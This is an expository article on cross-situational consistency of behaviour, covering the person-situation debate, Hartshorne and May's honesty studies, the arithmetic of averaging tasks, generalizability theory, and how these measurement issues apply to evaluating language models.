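# Cross-situational consistency of behaviour and the predictive validity of multi-task assessment

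## What consistency means, and what the debate is about

Cross-situational consistency is the degree to which individuals keep their rank order on a behaviour across different situations. Psychologists have argued since the 1920s about how consistent people are. People assume some consistency when they call somebody honest or anxious, as do employers and schools when they use a test to predict conduct elsewhere. Researchers now look for consistency in AI models too, where the practical concern is whether good behaviour in a test carries over to actual use.

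Suppose a pupil named Ben copies from his neighbour in a spelling test, but on the way home he returns the extra when a shopkeeper gives him too much change. Two people who disagree about whether Ben is consistent may mean different things by the word, which has three common senses.

### The same act, the same rank, the same pattern

On the strictest reading, a consistent person behaves the same way in every situation, so a dishonest student who copies answers on a test would also pocket change that isn't his. Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, calls this absolute consistency. Hardly anybody defends it, and she cites Douglas Kenrick and David Funder, who dismissed it as a straw man that even believers in traits reject.

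On a weaker reading, behaviour is consistent if individuals keep the same rank order across situations, even if everyone's behaviour changes. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, gives the example that almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the biggest talker at the party is probably also the biggest talker in the queue. The table below shows an invented case with four pupils, each of whom had ten chances to copy an answer and ten chances to keep extra change.

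| Pupil | Times copied in the spelling test | Times kept the extra change |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 4 |
| Ben | 7 | 2 |
| Clara | 5 | 1 |
| David | 3 | 0 |

All four are far more honest in the shop, so none of them shows absolute consistency. But they rank in the same order in both columns, and the correlation between the columns (a number from −1 to +1 for how closely two sets of scores move together) is 0.98.

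Suppose Ben behaves as before, but in the shop Ana keeps the change 9 times, Clara 5 and David 8. Ana and Clara now behave identically in both places, yet Ben drops from second place to last and the correlation falls to zero. Krahé makes a similar point with a group of four in which two people change dramatically and two do not. Concluding from the low correlation that people are inconsistent would be wrong about half of them. Rank-order consistency is a property of a group of individuals in a given set of situations, not of any one person.

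The third sense does apply to one person. Ben may copy whenever a bad mark would get back to his parents, and be honest whenever his cheating would lose a particular person money. If he does this term after term, his variation is itself predictable. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, call such patterns "if... then" relations and describe a way to measure them. They score each child's behaviour in a type of situation relative to the other children in that same type of situation. This removes the situation's average effect and leaves a profile of the child's own highs and lows, which they correlate with a second profile from separate occasions. If the highs and lows were only noise, the two profiles would agree no better than chance on average. One child at the summer camp they studied was much more verbally aggressive than the others after a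 warning from an adult, and less so than the others when a peer made a friendly approach. This child's two profiles correlated at 0.89, and another child's at 0.49.

This last sense is also the easiest to misuse, because almost any record of behaviour looks like a pattern in hindsight. The repeat measurement is therefore essential.

Temporal stability, the degree to which individuals keep their rank order when the same situation recurs, is different from all three. If the same pupils copy most in every spelling test from September to June, their behaviour is stable, but this doesn't show how they behave in the shop. According to Krahé, neither side of the debate seriously disputed that personality characteristics are stable over time. They disagreed about whether behaviour is consistent across different situations.

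### The measurement terms

A trait, or disposition, is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, so dishonesty is one of Ben's traits only if he is also dishonest outside the classroom. Psychologists have interpreted statements about traits in two ways. On the summary view, "Ben is dishonest" summarises cheating that somebody has already observed. On the dispositional view, it means that something in Ben makes him likely to cheat when he has the chance, even if he has had few chances so far. Only the dispositional view yields predictions, and critics of traits have mostly argued against that view.

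A situation is the set of circumstances in which a person acts. Researchers have usually defined situations by place and activity, such as an arithmetic test, the dining hall or the playground. Mischel and Shoda prefer to define them by psychological features, such as "a peer teased the child", which can occur in any of those places. A spelling test and a shop are different places, but they might be the same situation for a child who mainly fears getting caught. Some situations also leave no room for individual differences, so there is no rank order to compare with other situations. *Consistency Within and Across Situations*, a chapter on psychological measurement, gives the example of religious settings, where people who score low on honesty may behave as honestly as everyone else.

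A task is a situation built or chosen to score everyone's behaviour under the same conditions, such as a spelling test with a hidden copy of the original answer sheets.

A correlation that looks small can reflect a familiar relationship. W. W. Norton's chapter gives the example of a weather station's elevation and its average daily temperature, which correlate at −0.34. By the chapter's calculation, a correlation of 0.40 means that someone who uses a trait score to predict which of two equally common outcomes will occur is right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

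Reliability is the share of the differences in a score that would reappear if one repeated the measurement. If the reliability of the copying score is 0.80, four-fifths of the differences among pupils are lasting and the rest is luck, such as who happened to sit next to a good speller. High reliability does not establish what the score measures. A pupil who ticks "agree" on every item of a questionnaire will do so again next week, and will look reliably honest or dishonest depending on how the items are worded. This is response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale or one labelled option regardless of the item's content. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that in AI models, too, a trait and a bias can both produce robust individual differences and high reliability estimates.

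Predictive validity is the correlation between a score and a criterion, which is behaviour or performance observed later or elsewhere. An honesty test given at hiring has predictive validity if low scorers later steal more from the till. W. W. Norton's chapter cites a 1993 survey by Ones and colleagues in which some kinds of employment test had an average predictive validity of 0.41.

Convergent validity is agreement between different measures said to measure the same trait. One might compare Ben's own answers to a questionnaire, his teacher's rating of him and a count of his copied words. When such measures disagree, the children may be inconsistent, or the researcher may have grouped different things under one name, and it is hard to tell which. Gordon Allport argued for the second explanation in 1937, in a critique that Krahé recounts. A child might lie to escape punishment but have no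 reason to steal, because she gets plenty of pocket money. A researcher who counts both lying and stealing as dishonesty will call her inconsistent, even though her behaviour makes sense and she would do the same again.

### The positions in the person-situation debate

Trait psychologists, including Allport, Raymond Cattell, Hans Eysenck and J. P. Guilford, held that people carry dispositions with them, and that these explain why different people respond differently to the same situation. They expected people's rank order to hold, at least roughly, from one situation to the next. They usually collected questionnaires and ratings by people who knew the person, and analysed them with correlations. They did not claim that a trait determines each act. Seymour Epstein, a later defender, described a trait as a general tendency that appears over a sufficient sample of situations, and therefore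 wanted researchers to average many observations before looking for consistency.

Situationists denied that such broad dispositions explain much of people's behaviour. They included B. F. Skinner, whose behaviourism explains conduct by rewards and other features of the environment, and Albert Bandura and Walter Mischel, who held milder social learning theories. Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* set off the main round of the dispute. In Krahé's account, situationists agreed that behaviour is specific to situations, that differences between people within one situation are mostly measurement error, and that experiments are the right way to find out what triggers a given behaviour. They also did not regard variability as a defect, because a person who behaves the same way whatever the circumstances is failing to notice something. Mischel thought that people who distinguish finely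 between situations are well adapted.

W. W. Norton's chapter breaks the situationist case into three steps: no personality measure can predict very well what somebody will do; therefore situations matter more than traits; therefore personality assessment is a waste of time and ordinary people, who see character everywhere, are mistaken about one another. The inference from the first step to the second is weaker than it sounds, because situations don't necessarily explain all the variation in behaviour that traits leave unexplained. Some of it may be chance, and some may come from particular people responding to particular situations in their own way.

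The interactionists, notably Kenneth Bowers, David Magnusson and Norman Endler, argued for that remaining possibility. They held that a situation affects people through how they interpret it, and that people in turn choose and alter the situations they are in. They took consistency to mean coherence, so behaviour may differ from place to place as long as it follows lawfully from the person. *Consistency Within and Across Situations* gives their example of an anxious person who talks too much in one setting and withdraws in another. To establish coherence in Ben's case, a researcher would need to know how he tends to react to threats, whether he sees the spelling test as one, and why the two should be linked. In 1992 Krahé judged that the large-scale search for coherent patterns had yet to begin.

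Mischel ended up close to this camp. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004), he wrote that advocates on both sides had missed the point by treating person and situation as rivals for a fixed amount of influence. He imagined two people with the same average level of aggression. One bullies those he has power over and is charming to those above him, while the other does the reverse. The average does not show this difference, which most people who had to work with either man would want to know about.

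*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* offers another settlement, in which the situationists are right that traits predict momentary behaviour poorly and the trait psychologists are right that traits predict long-run trends well. Which factor appears to matter more overall, however, can depend on how a study is designed. *Consistency Within and Across Situations* reports the psychologists McFall and McDonel's point that an investigator can easily design an experiment so that persons, situations or their interaction has the largest effect. If the participants are very similar and the situations wildly different, for example, the situation will have the largest effect.

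### What counts as an individual when models are tested

These terms assume many separate individuals, each of whom can be observed a modest number of times. With AI models, there are few individuals, and researchers can observe each one many times. Hartshorne and May's 1928 study of dishonesty covered more than 10,000 schoolchildren. In *Machine individuality*, Wulff (2026) collected about 74.9 million responses from ten language models, or roughly 7.5 million each, by repeatedly giving them the same kinds of word-rating task.

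Repetition on this scale lets researchers measure the randomness in a model's answers almost as precisely as they like, because a model that starts each run from an empty conversation doesn't remember the earlier runs, as a child would. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models seven psychological instruments, five times each in Chinese and in English, and found the repeated answers reproducible enough to identify which model had produced them. But this shows only stability under recurring conditions, like Ben's from one spelling test to the next, and the language of the questions was associated with the resulting profile.

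Running each model more times does not increase the number of models in the sample, either. Suppose ten models take two different tests and their scores correlate at 0.40. By the standard approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.31 to 0.82, a range that includes both moderate negative and strong positive correlations. With 10,000 children and the same correlation, it would run from 0.38 to 0.42. Running each of the ten models a million times would make their scores more precise, but the interval for the correlation would stay nearly as wide.

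Even ten may be an overcount, because many models are related. Developers make new models by training an existing one further, averaging the parameters of several, or training one model on another's output. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in a single family, Qwen 2.5-7B. Models from different companies can also be related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared model parameters and confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French firm Mistral, is not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) concludes that models may agree because they share an origin.

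It is less clear how similarly related models behave. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how strongly they changed a model's responses when they appeared in the prompt, and compared the rankings between models. The rankings for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o mini, correlated at 0.44, while correlations between models from different families were near zero (−0.04 for o3 and DeepSeek-R1, for example). This is only one related pair on an unusual measure, and 0.44 is far from a perfect correlation. Relatedness could still distort correlations across models. If five models from one developer score high on two safety tests and five from another score low on both, the tests will correlate strongly even if scores on one don't predict scores on the other within either group. The sample would then be closer to two independent observations than to ten.

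It is also unclear what counts as one individual, because the same model can answer as itself or as an invented character, and some researchers treat the characters as the individuals. *Stick to your role!* separates two questions: whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does (rank order), and whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence (the order of values within one individual). *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) gave simulated characters the HEXACO inventory, a questionnaire that sorts human personality into six factors. The best solution had ten factors. With a less diverse set of characters, the honesty and humility factor did not appear, and the results also varied with the underlying model. The apparent consistency therefore reflected both the model and the set of characters, and the study does not interpret it as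 a stable psychological trait.

Others apply the human terms to the model itself but define them more narrowly. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses "personality" only for patterns in questionnaire answers, and "stable" only for patterns that persist across generation settings. It does not claim that anything enduring underlies them. This is again the summary view of traits, and like the human version, it gives no basis for a prediction about the shop.

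## The arithmetic of adding tasks

Ben's score for copying in a spelling test partly reflects how dishonest he is in general, partly something particular to Ben and spelling tests, and partly luck. How well the score predicts his honesty in the shop depends on how much each part contributes. More observations average out the luck, but only observations from other tasks also average out what is particular to Ben and spelling tests.

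### The parts of a score

Suppose a researcher gives several hundred pupils many chances to be dishonest, such as copying in a spelling test, keeping extra change, or misreporting their result in a game they play alone. She rescales the scores on each task so that they average zero and have a variance of 1 (variance is the usual measure of how much scores differ from one another). This leaves the rank order as it was. Each score is then a sum:

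score = person part + person-by-task part + remainder

The person part is Ben's average standing across all the tasks the researcher might have used. The person-by-task part is how much more or less dishonest he regularly is in this task than his person part would suggest. In an example from an account published by the Council of Europe, John is especially good on items 1 and 2 of a test, while Mary does badly on item 3 but well on item 17. The remainder consists of scoring errors and whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as who sits beside Ben.

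If the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to 1. In this example, the person part has a share of 0.20, the person-by-task part 0.40 and the remainder 0.40. These shares are invented, but real ones are often similar.

The correlation between two rescaled scores equals the variance they have in common. Copying in the spelling test and keeping the change have only the person part in common, so they correlate at 0.20. Two spelling tests a week apart also share Ben's particular attitude to spelling tests, so they correlate at 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60.

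### Repeating a task and adding new ones

Suppose the researcher averages ten spelling tests. The person part and the person-by-task part are the same in every test, so averaging does not change them. The remainders are independent, so the variance of their average is a tenth of 0.40, or 0.04. The average therefore has a variance of 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.04 = 0.64. Its correlation with the shop is the shared variance divided by the square root of this figure, or 0.20/√0.64 = 0.25. Using ten tests instead of one raises the correlation from 0.20 to 0.25, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.26.

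If she averages ten different tasks instead, the person-by-task parts also partly cancel, because they differ from task to task. The variance of the average falls to 0.20 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.28, and the correlation with the shop is 0.20/√0.28 = 0.38. With these variance shares, observing two different tasks once each predicts a third task exactly as well as observing one task endlessly.

The same reasoning works for any number of tasks. Call the average correlation between different tasks r, and the number of tasks k. The average of k tasks has a variance of r + (1 − r)/k, and two simple formulas follow:

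correlation with the average of k other tasks = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

correlation with one new task = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

The first is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. For ten tasks and r = 0.20, it gives 2/2.8, or 0.71. The second gives 0.38 for ten tasks and rises with k toward a ceiling of √r, which is 0.45 in this example. A researcher who reached that ceiling would know Ben's person part exactly, but not what is peculiar to Ben in the shop or what will happen there by chance.

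| What the researcher has observed | What she wants to predict | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One task, once | A different task | 0.20 |
| One task, ten times | A different task | 0.25 |
| Ten unlike tasks, once each | A different task | 0.38 |
| Unlimited unlike tasks | A different task | 0.45 |
| One task, ten times | The average of ten other tasks | 0.47 |
| Ten unlike tasks, once each | The average of ten other tasks | 0.71 |
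| The target task, once | The same task again | 0.60 |
| The target task, ten times | The same task again | 0.75 |

The increase from 0.20 to 0.71 comes only from averaging over more tasks. Both figures describe the same pupils with the same person share, so the pupils have not become more consistent. If r were zero, the Spearman-Brown formula would give zero even for a thousand tasks.

### Broad outcomes, narrow outcomes and single acts

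A school that wants to predict how honest its pupils will be across many settings over the coming year will learn much more from varied tasks than from repeating one task. The average score on ten different tasks correlates at 0.71 with the average on ten others, compared with only 0.47 for the average on ten spelling tests.

The shopkeeper only wants to know whether Ben will keep the change again, not whether he copies. Behaviour on a single earlier visit correlates at 0.60 with behaviour on the next. The average of ten unlike tasks correlates at 0.38, and adding more such tasks can't raise this above 0.45. Averaging the earlier visit with nine other tasks also gives 0.45, which is worse than using the visit alone. The best possible weighting of the visit and the nine tasks gives 0.62, only 0.02 more than the visit alone.

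This advantage of a close match depends on a large person-by-task share. If the person share were 0.20, the person-by-task share 0.05 and the remainder 0.75, one visit to the shop would correlate only 0.25 with the next, while the average of ten unlike tasks would correlate 0.38 with it. With the same person share, a single observation of the target beats ten unlike tasks only if the person-by-task share is above about 0.18. The choice between sampling widely and copying the target closely therefore depends partly on the sizes of these shares, which have to be estimated from data.

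Single acts remain hard to predict, whether from many unlike tasks or from repeats of the same one. If scores follow a bell curve and the researcher picks two pupils at random, the one who was more dishonest across ten unlike tasks will also be more dishonest in the shop about 62 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and perfect knowledge of the person part would be right 65 per cent of the time. Dishonesty over ten earlier visits to the shop correlates at 0.75 with dishonesty on the next visit, which still leaves 44 per cent of the variance unexplained. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, which analysed reports of feelings from 3,512 moments in the lives of 42 people, likewise found that high consistency was unusual for single responses and common for averages.

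The correlation is the same in both directions, so one act also predicts the average of ten other tasks at 0.38. Ziva Kunda and Richard Nisbett held that such predictions are always symmetrical, and used the example of two boys, Johnny and Danny, who take twenty spelling tests. Sedlmeier and Kilinc (2004) distinguish two ways of being better on average. Johnny might have the higher mean mark because of a few brilliant tests but lose to Danny on most of the others. His higher mean would then be a poor reason to expect him to beat Danny on the next test.

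### Matching the breadth of predictor and criterion

The psychologist Werner Wittmann turned this pattern into a general principle he called Brunswik symmetry, after Egon Brunswik, who had argued that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. A predictor and a criterion should be equally broad and cover the same content; otherwise their correlation will be lower than that of a better-matched pair. Wittmann and Klumb (2006), in *How to fool yourself with experiments in testing theories in psychological research*, describe four ways to violate this principle.

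In the worst case, the predictor and criterion don't overlap at all, as when an examination tests something nobody taught, and the correlation is zero even if both measures are perfectly reliable. A second mismatch pairs a broad predictor with a narrow criterion, as with the ten dissimilar tasks and the shop. The reverse pairs a narrow predictor with a broad criterion, and Wittmann and Klumb think psychologists do this habitually. Test designers often discard questions that correlate weakly with the rest, which makes the test more reliable but also narrower, and so a worse match for the broad outcomes they wanted to predict. Finally, two measures may be equally broad but overlap only in part. The correlation is then above zero, but it is hard to say whether it shows that they measure the same thing or different things.

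Wittmann and Klumb read the dispute between Epstein and Mischel as an instance of the second mismatch. Epstein had shown that averaging raises correlations, and Mischel replied that he wanted to predict behaviour in the specific situation. Both men would be right in the example. The average of the same ten tasks correlates 0.71 with the average of ten others and 0.38 with behaviour in the shop, so a researcher could cite either figure as the predictive validity of an honesty score.

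A narrow predictor is better than a broad one only when it covers the same kind of situation as the criterion. One spelling test and one visit to the shop are equally narrow, but they correlate at 0.20. If nobody has ever observed Ben in the shop, a broad predictor is the better choice, because it correlates at 0.38 with his behaviour on a single visit.

### Estimating the shares

These calculations require knowing the shares. In the simplest design for estimating them, every pupil does several tasks twice each. The average correlation between different tasks estimates the person share, 0.20. The average correlation between two occasions of the same task estimates the person and person-by-task shares together, 0.60. Subtracting the first from the second gives a person-by-task share of 0.40, which leaves 0.40 for the remainder.

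Generalizability theory extends this to designs with raters, occasions and other sources of variation. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, who developed it, define its subject as how adequately one can infer a "universe" score from a set of observations. Ben's universe score is his average over every observation the researcher would have accepted as equally good. A generalizability study first estimates the variance due to each source. A decision study then uses those estimates to project how reliable a test would be with, say, more tasks and fewer raters.

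Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module first published in 1992, works through an invented case. An investigator named Mary Smith wants to measure how well people write, and has raters mark essays on set topics. Her first study gives a variance of 0.25 for persons, 0.15 for person-by-topic, 0.04 for person-by-rater and 0.12 for the remainder. (Topics also differ in difficulty and raters in severity, but this doesn't affect the rank order if everyone writes on the same topics for the same raters.) She then considers a test with three topics and two raters. One divides each source of error by the number of observations over which it averages out:

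0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09

The generalizability coefficient, the theory's counterpart of reliability, is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74.

If Smith doubles the number of topics to six, reliability rises from 0.74 to 0.82. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.85, which is too high because the formula halves all the error, while the error from the two raters and their preferences for particular writers stays the same.

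A second investigator in Brennan's module, Sam Jones, uses the same three topics and is interested in no others. A person who writes unusually well on one of those topics is better at what Jones wants to measure, so the person-by-topic variance now counts as signal. The coefficient rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.04), or 0.88, although the marks are the same. However, Jones can draw no conclusion about a fourth topic. The effect on the coefficient can be much larger. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability in assessment centres depends on general and exercise performance*, obtained an average reliability of 0.38 or 0.91 from the same ratings of British police officers, depending mainly on whether they counted performance specific to an exercise as error or as signal.

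Smith's coefficient also measures only how consistently the writers are ranked. If she wanted to know whether each writer reaches a fixed standard, the difficulty of the topics and the severity of the raters would also matter, and the corresponding coefficient would be 0.68. Neither coefficient measures how often a rare act will occur.

For real tasks, person-by-task differences are often the largest part of the variance. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, analysed five sets of data in which raters scored practical work. The data came from mathematics tasks, a Californian science assessment, Marine Corps riflemen, Navy machinists, and a science task in which pupils used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside sealed boxes. Person-by-task differences made up 48 to 82 per cent of the total variance, while differences among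 raters were negligible. With one task and one rater, the coefficients ran from 0.12 to 0.32.

Shavelson and colleagues calculated that reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would take about 8 tasks in the Californian assessment, 15 in mathematics, 17 for the Navy, 23 in the other science study and 35 for the Marines. Because the raters contributed so little error, the Spearman-Brown formula gives nearly the same numbers for all but the Marines, where it gives 29. In a separate analysis of the Californian data, Brennan estimated variances of 0.298 for persons, 0.493 for person-by-task and 0.148 for the remainder. These give a coefficient of 0.73 for five tasks and three raters, and 0.82 for ten tasks and one rater, which requires a third fewer ratings.

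Most of these studies gave each task only once, so they cannot show whether a pupil who did badly on the sealed boxes would always do badly on them or just had a bad morning. Shavelson and colleagues could separate the two for 26 pupils who did two science tasks in May and again in October. Lasting person-by-task differences accounted for 32 per cent of the variance, and differences specific to a pupil, a task and an occasion for 59 per cent. By these estimates, scores on the same task in May and October would correlate at about 0.36, and scores on two different tasks at about 0.04. The sample was small and nearly all the pupils scored high, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, a large person-by-task share from a single session may be mostly chance variation on the day. If so, a pupil's score on one attempt at the target task will predict her later performance on it much less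 well than the share suggests.

Researchers have begun to apply the method to language models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses decision studies to choose between adding items, prompt wordings and repeats. Each of these has its own practical limits with human raters, but with models they all draw on one computing budget, so a researcher can trade them off freely. The paper projects the precision of an overall average, and it recommends the projections as a diagnostic tool because they depend on which prompts and judges were in the pilot study.

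### When the formulas mislead

The formulas assume that tasks correlate only because of the person part, but tasks can also correlate because they share a format. Suppose that ten honesty tasks are all questionnaires, and that a tendency to tick "agree" raises every correlation between them from 0.20 to 0.30. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.81, which looks like an improvement on 0.71. But if a second battery of ten tasks uses another format with an equally strong bias of its own, the two averages correlate at only 0.54. Adding tasks to both batteries widens the gap, because their reliabilities approach 1 while the correlation between them never rises above 0.67.

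Format had a smaller effect in the science tasks of Shavelson and colleagues, who gave 186 pupils two tasks by four methods: direct observation, the pupil's own notebook, a computer simulation and short written answers. Their variance estimates imply a correlation of 0.33 between two tasks given by the same method, and 0.28 between two tasks given by different methods. The effect of format could easily be larger in another design, and a researcher who uses only one format cannot measure it.

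A shared rater causes the same problem. If a judge favours one system's style, that preference affects the system's score on every item, so adding items does not average it out. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability approaches the system variance divided by the sum of the system variance and the system-by-judge variance. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine language models score the answers of 42 AI systems, each a model with a particular prompt. Across four sets of items, the ceiling for a single judge lay between 0.60 and 0.79. The existence of a ceiling follows from the algebra, but its level depends on which judges a researcher uses. It rose to between 0.80 and 0.93 when Anand left out three judges that he had included as probes, one of them deliberately weak.

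Anand also raised the ceiling to 0.99 for the eleven systems he tested by having the judges choose the better of two answers instead of marking each one separately. But the judges then showed a response bias, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

Repeats are misleading when they aren't independent. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models had saved earlier replies, so 99.8 per cent of the repeat judgments came back at first as identical copies. A researcher who didn't notice would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent with themselves.

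The shares also depend on the sample. In a class of very similar pupils, the person share shrinks, and so does every correlation that depends on it. Wittmann and Klumb calculate that a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.28 if the people in the sample are only half as spread out as the population. The person share is also hard to estimate from few individuals. Anand had 350,000 judgments but only 42 systems, and the uncertainty interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate.

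Finally, the new task has to come from the same pool as the old ones. The figure of 0.38 for the shop assumes that the researcher could have drawn the shop as one of her original tasks. If all ten of those tasks took place in a classroom with a teacher present, the correlations among them don't show how pupils behave unsupervised, and she would have to observe some pupils without supervision to find out.

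## People observed in several real situations

The variance shares in Ben's case are invented. To estimate real ones, psychologists must observe the same people in several situations. This is slow and expensive, so few have done it on any scale, and the largest attempt is one of the oldest.

### Cheating, lying and stealing among schoolchildren

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May directed the Character Education Inquiry, a five-year project at Teachers College, Columbia University. Their *Studies in Deceit* (1928) describes how more than 10,000 children behaved when they could cheat, lie or steal with no apparent risk of getting caught.

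In one classroom test, the researchers secretly recorded pupils' answers, then returned the papers with a key so that pupils could mark their own work. They counted any changed answer as cheating. Another test asked children to write numbers inside small scattered circles with their eyes shut, which is nearly impossible, so a child who did it well had almost certainly peeped. Outside lessons, children reported their own results in unsupervised athletic contests and played party games in which they could peek from under a blindfold. To test for stealing, the researchers left a coin in a box of puzzles that each child used and then returned.

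The often quoted correlation of about 0.2 comes from Hartshorne and May's tables, in which the correlations between different kinds of deception test average 0.23. The correlation was much higher when the same kind of test was repeated. Copying from an answer key correlated 0.79 with copying from a key on a parallel test about six months later, though other kinds of test may have been less stable. If the two figures are taken at face value, the person share is 0.23 and the person-by-task share is 0.56, which is even less favourable to a general trait of honesty than the invented shares for Ben. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation", as quoted in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of the philosopher John Doris's book *Lack of Character* (2002).

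Others drew milder conclusions from the same data. In *General and Specific Factors in Character*, Maller applied a test that Charles Spearman had devised for studying intelligence. If a single common factor explains all the correlations among four measures, then the correlation of A with B times that of C with D equals the correlation of A with C times that of B with D. For example, correlations of 0.30 and 0.12 for the first two pairs and 0.24 and 0.15 for the other two would pass, because both products are 0.036. Maller thought that the measures of character shared a common factor, and described it as a readiness to give up an immediate gain for a larger one later.

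In 1963, Roger Burton reanalysed the data without the least reliable tests and found that the largest single dimension accounted for 35 to 43 per cent of the variance in the rest. The largest dimension among six completely unrelated tests would still account for a sixth of the variance, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The dimension may also reflect something other than honesty. Brighter children cheated less, for example, perhaps because they had less need to.

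Combining tests gave higher correlations, as expected from the arithmetic. A battery of copying tests correlated 0.52 with a battery of tests of other kinds of classroom cheating. A companion volume reported five tests of helpfulness, such as whether a child would give away part of a new pencil set to children who had none. Any two correlated at about 0.20, but the five together correlated 0.61 with the child's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates. The five-test battery has a reliability of only 0.56, so its correlation with anything else could hardly exceed 0.75.

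The battery predicted the children's reputation among teachers and classmates well, but they knew the children from school, where the researchers also gave most of the tests. The 0.61 therefore does not show how well the battery would have predicted helpfulness at home or in the street.

Smaller studies of spontaneous behaviour gave similar averages. Theodore Newcomb (1929) had counsellors at a summer camp keep daily records of 51 "problem boys". Behaviours supposed to express the same trait, such as extraversion, correlated at about 0.14. George Dudycha (1936) recorded when more than 300 college students arrived at early classes, meals, appointments and other events. The average correlation between their punctuality in one setting and in another was 0.19.

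### Mischel's argument of 1968

These correlations had been published decades before Walter Mischel based a general argument on them in *Personality and Assessment*. He started from trait psychologists' expectations that people should roughly keep their rank from one situation to the next and that a good measure of a disposition should predict what they do.

He then reviewed the evidence trait by trait and found little support for either expectation. Questionnaires correlated with other questionnaires, but their correlations with anything else mostly fell between 0.20 and 0.30. He called a correlation in this range a "personality coefficient". A correlation of 0.30 leaves 91 per cent of the variance in behaviour unexplained.

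A defender of traits could blame poor measurement for the low consistency found across situations. Mischel's answer relied partly on the case of intelligence. As *Consistency Within and Across Situations* notes, he accepted that behaviour reflecting cognitive abilities was consistent across situations, so psychologists' methods could evidently detect consistency in at least one domain. He also accepted that people often behave in much the same way when the same situation recurs, which the records wouldn't show if they were mostly noise.

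Mischel concluded that "highly generalized behavior consistencies have not been demonstrated", with the possible exception of intelligence, and that the idea of traits as broad response dispositions was therefore untenable. He wanted psychologists to measure what people do in specific situations and to stop treating behaviour as a sign of hidden qualities. Krahé (1990), in *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*, quotes Mischel's conclusion as a prime example of how sensitive personality psychologists were to the issue. Two of them later wrote that if behaviour has no consistency, their field should disappear. Donald Peterson reached a similar verdict on clinical testing in the same year as Mischel. He noted, for instance, that patients gave different numbers and types of answers to inkblots depending on whether the examiner was friendly or distant.

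Mischel's conclusion depends heavily on the inference he marks with "therefore". Psychologists may have failed to demonstrate broad consistency because it does not exist, or because they had mostly compared one act with one other act. Single acts should correlate only weakly even if broad traits exist.

The supposed ceiling of 0.30 on the correlation between a trait and behaviour, which Richard Nisbett raised to 0.40 in 1980, summarises what researchers had found up to then, and no theory of behaviour requires it. Suppose that an act has several independent causes of equal strength, one of which is a trait. With four causes, the trait correlates with the act at 0.50 even if the researcher measures both perfectly, and with ten causes at 0.32. If Ben's honesty in the shop also depends on the sum involved, his mood, who is watching and how much he likes the shopkeeper, we should expect a correlation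 in about this range.

Krahé describes a crisis in social psychology that paralleled the one over traits. Allan Wicker argued in 1969 that people's stated attitudes did not predict their behaviour. Social psychologists also obtained better predictions by combining several behaviours into one score.

### Are the famous situational effects any larger?

David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) responded to the claim that traits are unimportant because they correlate with behaviour at only 0.30 or 0.40 by examining how large the effects of situations are. They took experiments that psychologists regularly cite as proof of the power of the situation and expressed the results as correlations. The table gives the values from Funder's own textbook chapter, published by W. W. Norton.

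| What the experimenters varied | What they measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for telling someone that a dull task was interesting | The participant's own later attitude to the task | −0.36 |
| How much of a hurry a passer-by was in | Helping a man slumped in a doorway | −0.39 |
| How many others could apparently hear someone having a seizure | Helping | −0.38 |
| How isolated the victim of electric shocks was from the participant | Obeying the order to continue | 0.42 |
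| How close the experimenter giving the orders was | Obeying the order to continue | 0.36 |

The numbers look small for such famous experiments. In the second, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students across a campus to give a talk. About 63 per cent of those with time to spare helped the man in the doorway, compared with 10 per cent of those in the greatest hurry. Despite this large difference, the correlation between hurry and helping was only about −0.39, because most of the students were in an intermediate hurry and were almost evenly divided between helping and not helping. The results of these classic studies were also unusually strong. A later review of social psychology experiments, cited in W. W. Norton's chapter, found a typical effect of only 0.21, with about two-thirds of effects between 0.06 and 0.36.

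The comparison has limits. The size of a situational effect depends on the design, so 0.39 partly reflects how late Darley and Batson made their students. The correlations also compare one version of an experiment with another, so they don't measure how far the behaviour in any one version differed from what people had predicted. In a standard version of the obedience study, 26 of 40 people gave what they believed was the maximum shock, and much of the experiment's fame comes from how far this exceeded anybody's predictions.

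In *Character and Consistency*, Doris also objects to Funder and Ozer's claim that situationists often take their experiments to imply correlations close to 1.0. He says he knows of no situationist who believes this.

Funder and Ozer showed that it is inconsistent to dismiss a correlation of 0.40 for a trait but consider it large for a situation. However, weak situational effects do not show that people behave consistently. Even if hurry correlates with helping at only −0.39, the students who helped that day might have been no more helpful than the others the following week.

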